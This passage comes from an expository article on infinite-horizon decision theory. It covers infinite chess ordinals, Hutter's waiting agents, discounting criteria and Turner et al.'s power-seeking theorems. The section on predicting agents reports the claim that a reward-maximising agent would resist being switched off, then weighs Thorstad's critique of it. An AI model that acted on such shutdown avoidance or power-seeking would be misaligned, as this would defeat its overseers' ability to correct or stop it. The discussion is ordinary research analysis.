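With larger values, Black can extend the game more than once before White wins. With value ω·2, he can choose a delay of any finite length, and when it runs out, he can choose another. With value ω², he first chooses the number of delays, then chooses the length of each one when it begins.

Evans and Hamkins built positions with value ω² from two parts. In the first, a long column of locked pawns keeps White's mating pieces shut in. Black moves a rook n squares up the column, where a white pawn captures it and leaves a hole. White then needs about n pawn moves to bring the hole down to the trapped pieces. In the second, another black rook can attack White's king. Each of White's pawn moves gives Black time to move this rook any distance k away and start checking. The king walks towards it, one square per check, and after about k checks the rook has to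 retreat or be lost, which gives White time for one more pawn move before the checks resume.

By linking infinitely many such columns, they reached ω³. Black's first move decides how many of the columns White will have to work through.

*A Position in Infinite Chess with Game Value ω^4* (Evans, Hamkins and Perlmutter, 2017) replaces the checking rook with rows of bishops that can make longer series of threats. These threats can delay each step of White's main plan by order ω² instead of ω, which raises the game value to ω⁴. All the positions with values from ω² upwards contain infinitely many pieces.

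Bolan and Tsevas (2026) proved in *Universality of Infinite Chess* that every countable ordinal is the value of some position with infinitely many pieces. An ordinal is countable if the ordinals below it can each be matched with a different whole number. Evans and Hamkins had already shown that no position can have an uncountable value, because a player never has more than countably many legal moves. Together, the two results settle the open question of how high the values can go in positions with infinitely many pieces.

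In Bolan and Tsevas's main construction, bishops chase each other through a tree of long diagonals. The players take turns choosing a safe square, of which there may be infinitely many, and a player who has none left loses. By changing the shape of the tree, Bolan and Tsevas can reproduce any game in which two players alternately name whole numbers and every win comes after finitely many moves. Captures and pawn moves are so frequent that the construction works even under the fifty-move rule. With infinitely many pieces, that rule no longer limits the length of a game.

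Much less is known about positions with finitely many pieces. *Infinite chess* (Brunner, 2018) gives values of the form ω·n as the highest known, and the 2026 proof does not cover such positions.

Bolan and Tsevas also study a version in which no piece can move more than seven squares. With finitely many pieces, a player has finitely many moves at each turn, so by König's argument every forced win has a bound on its length, even though the board is infinite. With infinitely many pieces, value ω is possible again. In one of their positions, Black's only legal moves are pawn moves that each free one of infinitely many trapped white knights, and he can choose a knight as far from his king as he likes.

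### Unlimited computation and a single reward

These theorems allow a policy to be any rule, including one that no program could follow. Evans and Hamkins show that restricting policies to programs can change the result. In one of their positions, White's king pursues Black's king up a branching system of corridors, some of which end in a trap where White gives mate. Black can draw by following an endless path through the corridors, but no program, however much time and memory it has, can pick the right turning at every fork. White has a simple program that beats every program Black could use, although the position is a draw when any policy is allowed.

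The theorems also leave out discounting and rewards during play. In infinite chess only the result counts, whereas the defender in the toy model of the fortress captured because it earned something before the mate. Suppose White receives 1 for giving mate and nothing else. In the position with the sliding rook, White is certain to receive that 1, so the position is worth 1 without discounting or a time limit. Under any fixed limit, Black can move the rook far enough to delay the mate past the limit, so White's guaranteed total is 0.

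With a discount factor below 1, White always receives a positive reward, but Black can make it as small as he likes, so no positive minimum is guaranteed before Black moves. White should accept an immediate reward of 0.01 instead of playing this position against the best defence if he discounts at any constant rate, but refuse it if he does not discount.

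## Environments in which a long horizon makes an agent wait

In infinite chess, Black can postpone mate by moving a rook far enough away. An agent can also keep waiting without an opponent if its environment gives larger rewards for waiting longer. Hutter constructed two such environments and discussed them under the phrase "immortal agents are lazy". In each environment, there is a best policy for every fixed time limit, but as the limit grows, these policies approach one that receives no reward.

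### Stopping once

The simpler case comes from Hutter's paper on average reward. At each step the agent either waits or stops. Waiting pays nothing. Stopping at step k pays a single reward of

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

and there are no rewards after it. Stopping is worth 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. The reward rises with every step but never reaches 1.

With a fixed time limit m, the agent stops at step m, the last one that counts. Raising the time limit from 100 to 1,000 makes it wait another 900 steps for an extra reward of 0.009. As m grows without bound, so does the stopping step. In the limit, the agent therefore waits at every step and earns 0, although it could have earned almost 1.

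The undiscounted endless sum has no best policy here, because stopping at step k+1 always beats stopping at step k, by 1/(k(k+1)). Never stopping earns the same reward as stopping at step 1, and no policy earns less. A designer who is content with 99 per cent of the reward can tell the agent to stop at step 100, but the objective gives no reason to choose that step over the next. Hutter attributes the problem to the undiscounted sum's equal weighting of early and late rewards, which may be acceptable under a fixed limit and can be catastrophic without one. A discounted sum does have a best stopping step, but an agent with a rolling limit of two or more steps never stops, because it always plans to stop later.

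### Working for a holiday

The second case is in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where Hutter describes an agent that can take s² days of holiday after working s days in a row. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each earned day of holiday it takes, and 0 for each working day or unearned day off.

Long blocks of work pay better than short ones. Ten days in a row earn 100 days of holiday, while two separate blocks of five earn only 50 in total. An agent with a fixed limit m therefore does all its work at the start and spends the rest of its life on holiday. If m = s + s², it works s days and earns s², which in terms of m is

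$$m+\tfrac12-\sqrt{m+\tfrac14}$$

For m = 110, this gives ten days of work and a total reward of 100. Repeatedly working two days and then taking four off would earn about two thirds of m.

| Fixed limit m | Days of work | Days of holiday | Holiday as a share of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 90.9% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

As the time limit grows, the agent earns more reward in total and takes its first day off later. As the limit goes to infinity, its policy approaches working every day forever, which earns a total reward of 0. "Lazy" is an odd word for this agent, because it always works and never collects a reward.

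Unlike the stopping example, where no endless policy is best, this environment has endless policies that do very well. Repeating ten days of work and 100 days of holiday gives an average reward of 10/11. The agent can do better still by adding a day of work each round, working one day for one day of holiday, then two for four, then three for nine. After 100 rounds it has worked 5,050 days and had 338,350 days of holiday, and its average reward tends to 1, the highest possible.

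### A bad limit of good policies

Let $\pi_m$ be the best policy under the fixed limit m, and let $V_m$ be the total reward up to step m. In the stopping example,

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}V_m(\pi_m)=1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad V_\infty\Big(\lim_{m\to\infty}\pi_m\Big)=0$$

The policies converge, in the sense that the action they choose at any given step eventually stops changing as m grows. For every time limit beyond step k, the policy waits at step k. In the holiday example, for every time limit of at least k + k², the policy works on day k. But each of these policies earns its whole reward after it switches from one action to the other, and the switch comes later as m grows, so the limiting policy never switches and earns nothing.

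Hutter defined the limit so that it always exists. For each step, he takes the set of actions that the agent would choose under the time limits m, m+1, m+2 and so on, and keeps those that remain in the set however large m becomes. If there are finitely many actions, at least one remains. If the best action alternates between odd and even time limits, both remain and the agent may take either. In his two examples, only the wrong action remains at each step.

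The same construction works for the fortress defender, because its best policies converge to refusing for ever, which holds the draw. A designer who wants to remove the time limit therefore has to check what the limiting policy earns, as well as whether the recommended actions converge.

### Hutter's condition, and his doubt

Hutter suspected that the trouble comes from environments in which actions and their consequences are far apart in time. In some environments the choice of limit makes no difference. If the agent predicts the next symbol of a sequence, earns 1 for each correct guess and can't influence the sequence, its best guess is the same under every limit. The choice also makes no difference in a series of n-move games against a perfect opponent, as long as the limit reaches at least n moves ahead.

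He groups such properties under the name separability. Environments that the agent cannot influence, or that consist of independent episodes, are strongly separable. Weakly separable environments include those in which a learning agent's share of wrong choices tends to zero. He conjectures that an agent without a time limit behaves correctly in weakly separable environments.

Nobody can test the conjecture until its condition is more precise. Hutter's list of weakly separable environments includes those he calls farsighted, meaning that the recommended action converges as the time limit grows. The holiday environment is farsighted, and the agent without a time limit fails in it, so the example counts against the conjecture as he worded it. He knew that an agent could fail in a farsighted environment, and says that he uses the labels "weak" and "strong" loosely.

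The conjecture goes back to a report of December 2000. There Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, also says that he does not know how much the choice of limit matters. It might be a marginal matter as long as the limit is large and simple to describe, or it might turn out to be a central problem for planning in any general AI system. He repeated the doubt almost word for word in 2003. His example of a large, simple limit is

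$$m=2^{2^{16}}$$

which has 19,729 digits.

A very large time limit favours exploration, because an agent gains more from learning about its environment when it has longer to use what it finds. Hutter expected most problems of balancing exploration against immediate reward to disappear if the limit is large enough. But an enormous limit reaches far beyond the period over which he could prove the predictions of AIXI, his theoretical learning agent, to be reliable. AIXI predicts the future by considering all computable environments, giving more weight to those that a short program can describe, and his proof covered only spans much shorter than the agent's past experience. He thought that errors about the distant future might largely cancel out, and said he could prove this for environments made up of independent episodes.

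In the holiday environment, Hutter's large time limit makes the agent work for about $2^{2^{15}}$ days, a number with 9,865 digits, before its first day off. This plan is optimal for that limit, but any real machine would break down long before the holiday began, having earned nothing. Learning would not prevent this either. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the environment's rule and then behave just like the agent that knew it from the start.

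### Why farsighted agents avoid ending a game

Letting a discount factor γ approach 1 can produce the same failure as letting a fixed limit grow, and Hutter warns that the limiting policy may again perform very poorly. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study a different effect of high discount factors. They fix the environment and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

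Their environments have finitely many states. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, possibly with some chance involved, and the reward depends only on the state the agent is in. A terminal state is one that the agent can never leave. A small graph, simpler than the one in their paper, is enough to show the argument:

```
start ---> E   (game over, stays for ever)
start ---> J ---> A   (stays for ever)
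           J ---> B   (stays for ever)
```

The agent can end the game at once by moving to E, or continue to the junction J and then choose A or B. Suppose the agent maximises average reward, which is how Turner and colleagues treat the case γ = 1 in their main results. The single step at J then makes no difference, and the agent goes to whichever of the three final states has the highest reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states.

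| Reward at E | Reward at A | Reward at B | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | E |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | E |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

Ending the game is best in two cases and continuing is best in four. The general proof pairs each reward function for which E is strictly the best place to stay with the one obtained by swapping the rewards of E and A. Under the swapped rewards, A is the best place to stay, so continuing is optimal. Different reward functions have different partners, so those that favour ending can't outnumber those that favour continuing. The third final state, B, adds more reward functions that favour continuing, which puts them in the majority.

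Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit, and describe its members as voting between two actions. They say an action tends to be optimal if it never loses the vote in any orbit. The size of the majority depends on the number of alternatives. If J led to 1,000 final states with different rewards, ending the game would be best in one of every 1,001 arrangements.

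The discount factor matters because it decides how much those later alternatives count. At γ = 0 the agent compares only E and J, and each has the higher reward equally often. For any γ below 1, ending the game is better when

$$R(E) > (1-\gamma)\,R(J)+\gamma\max\{R(A),R(B)\}$$

If each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the right-hand side has a mean of 1/2 + γ/6. The probability that ending is optimal is therefore

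$$\frac12-\frac{\gamma}{6}$$

which falls from a half at γ = 0 to a third as γ approaches 1. With 1,000 final states beyond J, the probability is again a half at γ = 0, but it is about 5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 0.1 per cent in the limit.

Turner and colleagues apply the argument to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but varying the scoring. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final screen. In their example, moving left leads straight to such a state, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns of play possible. For most ways of assigning rewards to screens, an agent that maximises average reward doesn't go left, even though most of those reward functions don't resemble the game's real score.

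Tic-tac-toe against an opponent with a fixed policy works similarly. A move that ends the game leaves the agent with one final board for ever, while a move that continues it usually leaves several final boards to choose from. Most reward functions over boards therefore favour continuing over ending the game, whether by a win or a loss. A player with the ordinary reward for winning has no such reason to pass up a win. The board has only nine squares, so the agent can postpone the end for a few moves at most.

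### The conditions for the result

The result for average reward applies only if the agent faces a choice between two branches. The long-run patterns available on one branch must include a relabelled copy of those on the other, and neither branch's patterns may share states with patterns elsewhere. The theorem covers where the agent ends up, so the agent may still pass through a state that it can leave. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that pauses in the middle of a room. For most reward functions it will not stay on that spot for ever, but it may well stop there for a while. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so it has to avoid that state altogether if it is to end up elsewhere.

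A second theorem holds for every discount factor but requires a closer match. One action's possible futures must include a copy of the other's at every step. The small graph does not meet this condition, because the agent reaches E one step sooner than it can reach A or B. If ending the game also took an extra step, through its own junction, the theorem would apply.

For discount factors just below 1, the published results are less complete than for γ = 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there, and they prove that power changes continuously with γ. An action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 therefore also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the matching result about how often an action is optimal to future work. All the theorems assume that the agent observes the state fully and follows an optimal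 policy, which trained systems rarely do.

### Waiting for more and keeping options open

The agent in the small graph never waits. If its reward function ranks B highest, it goes to J, then to B, and collects B's reward from then on. It avoids E because B is better, and it gains nothing from being able to go to A as well. The open options matter to an observer who does not know the reward function and wants to guess what the agent will do.

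The definition of power takes the observer's point of view. It averages the value of the best policy over the reward functions R that the observer considers possible:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s. The formula subtracts the reward of s, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, E has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and J has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

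An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first move is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to every outcome the other does and one more, but going there is a detour for most reward functions.

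Hutter's agents wait for a different reason. Each has a single, known reward function that gives more reward for further delay. If stopping at step k gave 1/k instead of (k−1)/k, the agent would stop at step 1 under every fixed limit, although that closes off all its later choices. In the small graph, by contrast, no reward grows with time, but most reward functions still make the agent continue.

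Turner's theorems don't cover Hutter's two environments, because those environments need infinitely many states to record the step number or the length of the current block of work. With finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the state, some policy achieves the best average reward. An agent that follows that policy receives that average, so it can't put off every reward for ever when a better average is available.

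### From counting reward functions to predicting an agent

Turner and colleagues, who had AI systems in mind, suggest that an agent seeking a high average reward would generally stop people from switching it off, if it could. The main objection is that nobody picks a trained system's goals by shuffling rewards among states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Swapping two of these values can produce an agent that avoids shutdown, and most rearrangements of them do. But the agent maximises the values it has, so the rearrangements are relevant only if it could easily have ended up with one of them.

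Thorstad compares this to a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If blackmail and murder are added, at −150 and −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and a crime is the best choice in 18 of them. But adding crimes to the list does not make this person more likely to have grown up to prefer one. Thorstad argues that the same holds for a capable system with reasonable, if imperfect, training.

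Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states where the agent can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this conclusion, designers could make an agent safe simply by offering it a Dreamland. Alternatively, one could reply that a sensible agent would value all these states alike. But then we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states, and Thorstad concludes that the number was little help in predicting shutdown either.

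This objection doesn't affect the theorems, since they don't assume that anyone draws a reward function at random. They apply to the orbit of any reward function, including one that a designer has chosen with care. But using the majority within an orbit to predict how a particular system will behave does require an assumption about likelihood, because counting gives every rearrangement equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. They reply that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to specify. That may be true, but counting rearrangements does not measure how hard it is.

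Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimal policies in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any decision procedure whose choice someone can redirect by changing a parameter. In one of their examples, a procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of its six settings lead to B even though it optimises nothing. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the step from optimal to learned policies as bringing the theory closer to real systems.

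This answers critics who point out that trained systems are rarely optimal, but not Thorstad's objection, because "most" still means most parameter settings, each counted equally. If training nearly always produced the setting 1, the six-setting procedure would nearly always choose A. Predicting what a trained agent will do at a fork requires evidence about which goals its training tends to produce, as well as a count of the goals it could have had.

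## Ways to compare endless streams of reward

An agent with no last step needs a rule for comparing endless streams of reward, because the undiscounted sum often does not converge. Four common rules are average reward, the discounted sum, the overtaking criterion and Blackwell optimality, and they give different answers on some choices. Turner and colleagues used average reward to rank final states.

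### One choice, four answers

The average reward of a stream $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ is the limit of its running average, if that limit exists:

$$U=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_m}{m}$$

The discounted sum, by contrast, always has a value if the rewards are bounded.

The overtaking criterion compares the running totals of two streams, without giving either stream a score. It ranks the first at least as high as the second if, from some step onward, the first's total is never lower. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) compare the expected totals of two policies this way in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, though they don't use the name.

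A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor γ from some critical value up to, but not including, 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the idea to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell.

Suppose that an agent is about to enter a cycle that pays 0 and 3 in turn for ever. It can enter at once, or it can take a single reward of 1 and enter one step later:

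```
enter at once:   0  3  0  3  0  3 ...
take 1 first:    1  0  3  0  3  0 ...
```

| Criterion | Enter at once | Take 1 first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.57 | Take 1 first |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 14.21 | 13.79 | Enter at once |
| Overtaking (running totals) | 0, 3, 3, 6, 6, 9, … | 1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7, … | No ranking |
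| Blackwell optimality | Best for every γ above 0.5 | Best for every γ below 0.5 | Enter at once |

Taking the 1 delays a cycle worth 1.5 per step, so on balance it loses half a point. The running totals never show a steady deficit of half a point, because the option that is ahead changes at every step. The long-run average doesn't show the loss either, because half a point spread over endless time averages to zero.

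The discounted sum does register it when γ is close to 1. In an environment with finitely many states, the discounted sum of a policy that always acts the same way in the same state is then approximately

$$\frac{U}{1-\gamma}+b$$

where b does not depend on γ. Here U is 1.5 for both choices, while b is −0.75 for entering at once and −1.25 for taking the 1 first. Average reward looks only at U. Blackwell optimality uses b to break ties in U, and if b ties as well, it uses smaller terms that the approximation leaves out.

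With finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists. The discounted value of each rule that assigns one action to each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such curves cross only finitely many times unless they are identical. Since there are finitely many rules, there is a last crossing, after which the ranking stays fixed as γ approaches 1. With infinitely many states, there may be no last crossing. For example, Hutter's stopping problem has no Blackwell-optimal policy because the best stopping step keeps rising as γ approaches 1.

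The overtaking criterion can fail to rank two policies only when their average rewards are equal. Bowling and colleagues prove that if the averages differ, the policy with the higher average eventually has the higher total reward and stays ahead. If the averages are equal, the criterion still ranks the policies whenever the gap between their totals converges to a nonzero number.

### What average reward leaves out

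Suppose an agent receives 0 at each of its first million steps and 1 at every step after that. Its running average is 0.5 after two million steps and 0.999 after a billion, and the limit is 1, which is also the average reward of an agent that received 1 from the start. Hutter proves that no finite initial stretch affects the limit, and calls this an obvious problem. A policy can make bad choices for any finite length of time and still be optimal by this criterion, as long as the damage doesn't last.

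Average reward does not distinguish between outcomes in tasks that end. The fortress defender in the toy model loses 89 points by capturing and then receives nothing, so its average is 0, the same as if it had held the draw for ever. The other criteria favour refusing to capture. The total from capturing drops below 0 at the mate and stays there, so refusing overtakes it, and refusing also has the higher discounted return for every γ above about 0.741.

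Dewanto and Gallagher describe a way to keep using average reward in tasks that end. The designer adds a step that returns the agent to the start for another round, instead of leaving it in a final state with no reward. The average then measures reward per step over many rounds. This changes the objective to favour faster wins, as in Hutter's series of games within a limited number of moves. If each win gives a reward of 1, a player who wins every game in 20 steps averages 1/21, counting the added step, while one who needs 100 steps averages 1/101.

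Even when two policies have the same undiscounted total reward, only one may be Blackwell optimal. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example with three states and two policies, each of which collects a total of 2 before reaching a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Their average rewards are also equal, but only the policy that collects more of its reward at the first step is Blackwell optimal. In 1969, Arthur Veinott connected the criteria through a sequence of tests. The first compares average rewards, the second compares the b terms, and each later test compares a smaller term. In a finite environment, a policy that passes enough of these tests is Blackwell optimal.

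### When the average and the discounted value agree

Hutter asked how average reward relates to discounting when the weights need not shrink by a constant factor. He gives the reward at step i a weight $\gamma_i$ that depends on the step's date, not on its distance from the present. Let $\Gamma_k$ be the sum of all weights from step k onward. The discounted value at step k is then a weighted average of the rewards still to come:

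$$V_k=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i$$

Setting $\gamma_i=\gamma^i$ gives ordinary discounting, rescaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

His theorem assumes that the rewards are bounded, the weights have a finite sum, and no weight is larger than the one before it. If the average reward U exists and $V_k$ converges as k grows, the two limits are equal. The result holds for any stream of rewards, so the environment may contain irreversible events and hidden information. In this limit, the agent ages while its discount weights stay fixed, which is different from raising γ towards 1.

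Both limits have to exist, but often only one does. Hutter's examples use streams of ones and zeros. His "harmonic" weights are $1/(k\ln^2 k)$, which shrink only slightly faster than $1/k$.

| Stream | Average reward | Geometric weights $\gamma^k$ | Quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)) | Harmonic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Alternates between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
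| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between 0 and 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the runs grow without limit, but an agent with geometric weights always looks the same distance ahead. It sees almost only ones at the start of a long run of ones and almost only zeros at the start of a long run of zeros, so the value keeps fluctuating. With quadratic weights, the agent looks further ahead as it ages and includes more and more runs, so the value converges.

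The condition on the weights matters too. If the stream is 1, 0, 1, 0, … and every odd step has weight 0, the discounted value is 0 at every age, while the average is 1/2.

Hutter's proof rewrites $V_k$ in terms of the running averages of the stream. If all the running averages from step k−1 onward lie within δ of U, then

$$|V_k-U|\le\left(1+\frac{2k\gamma_k}{\Gamma_k}\right)\delta$$

The fraction $k\gamma_k/\Gamma_k$ is the ratio of the agent's age k to $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, a measure of how far ahead the agent looks. With quadratic weights, the fraction is always below 1, so the error is at most 3δ and goes to zero as δ does. With geometric weights, the fraction is (1−γ)k, which grows without limit. At γ = 0.99 and step 10,000, the bound on the error is 201δ.

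Hutter's theorem compares two measures of the same stream, so it does not imply that an agent that maximises a discounted sum also maximises its average reward. Suppose an agent chooses between 1 now followed by 0.4 at every later step, and 0 now followed by 0.5 at every later step. At γ = 0.9 the discounted totals are 4.6 and 4.5, so the agent takes the first. The theorem holds for both streams, since their discounted values settle at 0.4 and 0.5, but the agent has chosen the one with the lower average.

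### A horizon that grows with age

The effective horizon, given in the table, is the number of steps that hold half of the remaining weight. How fast it grows determines which limit guarantees the other. If it grows in proportion to the agent's age or faster, the discounted value converges whenever the average does. If it grows in proportion to age or more slowly, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. If it grows exactly in proportion to age, each limit exists whenever the other does.

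| Discount | Weight of step k | Effective horizon at step k | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m−k+1)/2 | 951 for m = 2,000 | 501 for m = 2,000 |
| Geometric | $\gamma^k$ | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 69 for γ = 0.99 | 69 for γ = 0.99 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | k | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power | $k^{-1-a}$, with a above 0 | About $(2^{1/a}-1)k$ | About 300 for a = 0.5 | About 3,000 for a = 0.5 |
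| Harmonic | $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | About k² | About 10,000 | About 1,000,000 |

Hutter recommends quadratic discounting. Its main attraction is that the designer does not have to choose a time scale, such as m or γ, before knowing how long the task's consequences take to appear. The agent's plans also stay stable as it ages, because each reward's weight is fixed by its date. Hutter compares quadratic discounting to human planning, since people aged k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

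Weights of 1/(k(k+1)) make the agent extremely short-sighted at the start, because the first step carries half of the total weight. The agent would prefer a reward of 1 at step 1 and nothing afterwards to a reward of 0 at step 1 and 0.99 at every later step. This is a bad way to begin if early mistakes are irreversible. A designer could start k at 1,000 instead of 1, but that number is again a time scale the designer has to choose.

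### The case against a constant γ

With a constant γ, an agent looks equally far ahead at every age, and however far that is, some task requires looking further. One example is the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Citing earlier work, Hutter reports that for every γ below 1, a player who follows the best Bayesian policy can settle on the worse machine for good, even though it updates its beliefs correctly and maximises its expected discounted reward.

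A small example shows how this happens. One machine always pays 0.5. The other pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the player believes with probability p that it pays 1. A single try would settle the question, and a player with a constant γ makes that try only if

$$p>\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

The threshold is about 9 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 1 per cent at γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9 and p = 5 per cent, the player never tries the second machine. If that machine does pay 1, the player earns half of what it could forever, and its belief never changes because it gets no new evidence. If the machines pay out randomly, an early run of bad luck can push a player's estimate below the threshold, with the same result.

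A player with quadratic weights and the same 5 per cent belief does try the second machine, at step 36 or 37, which are equally good for it. By then its horizon is long enough for the possible gain to justify the reward it risks losing on one try. The player with constant γ makes no mistake by its own standard, because the try would have lowered its expected discounted reward. The example counts against constant discounting only for a designer who cares about the long run.

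Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that some reasonable preferences do not fit any constant γ. He imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths and can jump down to the next path but can't climb back. He assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to the middle and 50 to the high one, and further utilities to four routes that include jumps. He looks for rewards that reproduce these numbers in a model with one state per path. At γ = 0.9, the utilities of the high path and the four routes determine the rewards, but those rewards give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Every other constant γ also reverses the order.

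Such conflicts arise because a constant γ discounts every step by the same factor. If two continuations differ in value by 100 and γ = 0.9, adding the same step before both reduces the gap to 90, whatever that step is. The step's reward adds the same amount to both, so it can't change the gap. Adjusting rewards therefore can't make the gap 90 after a step on one path and 50 after a step on another. Pitis proposes a discount factor that depends on the state and the action. It can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run.

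Pitis's objection applies more to the ranking of inferior policies than to the choice of the best one. He also shows that a model with a constant γ can match the true utility of the optimal policy, even though it gets the utilities of other policies wrong. An agent that can carry out the optimal policy may therefore lose nothing by using a constant γ.

### Agents that cannot represent the best policy

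When an environment has too many states to list, designers use function approximation, in which a formula with relatively few adjustable numbers determines the agent's action in every state. The formula usually can't express the optimal policy, so the agent can't carry it out. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that under function approximation, discounting leaves the agent without a proper objective in continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or cooling a data centre.

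Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy always exists when the agent can use any policy, but there may be none in a restricted set, because one policy can be better than another in some states and worse in others.

Suppose the world alternates between states X and Y whatever the agent does. Action a gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and action b gives 0 in X and 1.05 in Y. The agent's formula can't distinguish the states, so if we ignore random mixtures, the agent must always play a or always play b. At γ = 0.9 the values are as follows.

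| Policy | Discounted sum from X | Discounted sum from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.5 |
| Always b | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

Neither policy is better in both states, so the definition doesn't rank them. Average reward prefers b.

A designer could combine the two discounted columns into one score by giving each state a weight. One option is to count only the state in which the agent starts. Naik and colleagues reject this for continuing tasks because it gives too much importance to the beginning of a long life, and the agent may never see its first state again. Another option is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it. Here the weights are equal, and the scores are 5 and 5.25, exactly ten times the average rewards. This happens because, if the agent begins in a state drawn according to its long-run visiting frequencies, its expected reward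 at every later step is the average reward U, so its discounted sum is U/(1−γ). Discounting therefore has no effect on the ranking, whatever the value of γ.

Ordinary discounted learning methods do not necessarily maximise average reward. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in the present state, and that choice depends on γ. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. The agent keeps taking the 1 unless γ is large enough to make it wait for the 2.

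Naik and colleagues also consider raising the discount factor γ until the agent finds a Blackwell-optimal policy, which also maximises average reward. This works in theory, but the critical γ depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Many learning methods also become unstable as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising average reward directly.

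### Replies in defence of discounting

Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish tasks where discounting is part of the problem, with γ standing for an interest rate or a chance of survival, from those where the designer adds it for convenience. If the agent may stop at any step, it makes sense to give more weight to rewards near its present state. The argument about continuing tasks is then much weaker, because the agent may never get past the early part of its life.

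Even an artificial γ makes the best policy easier to compute. Each round of the standard update shrinks the largest error in the estimated values by at least a factor of γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to one per cent of its starting size, while at γ = 0.99 this can take 459. The corresponding method for average reward may fail to converge. The theory of average reward also depends on which states the agent can return to, and a learning agent may not know this. Discounting makes estimates from limited experience less variable, but adds some bias.

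When γ is used as a tool for these reasons, its value matters a great deal. Dewanto and Gallagher ran a standard learning method on a grid-navigation task in which the critical γ was about 0.83. Higher values slowed learning, and lower ones led to worse policies. The critical value is hard to calculate even with exact knowledge of the environment, and it varies between tasks of the same type. When γ is very close to 1, limited numerical precision may also erase the small differences that separate a Blackwell-optimal policy from one that only has the best average.

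Bowling and colleagues defend summed reward on more general grounds. They examine Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. They start from a person's preferences between finite histories, and between lotteries over them, and ask when a reward function can represent those preferences.

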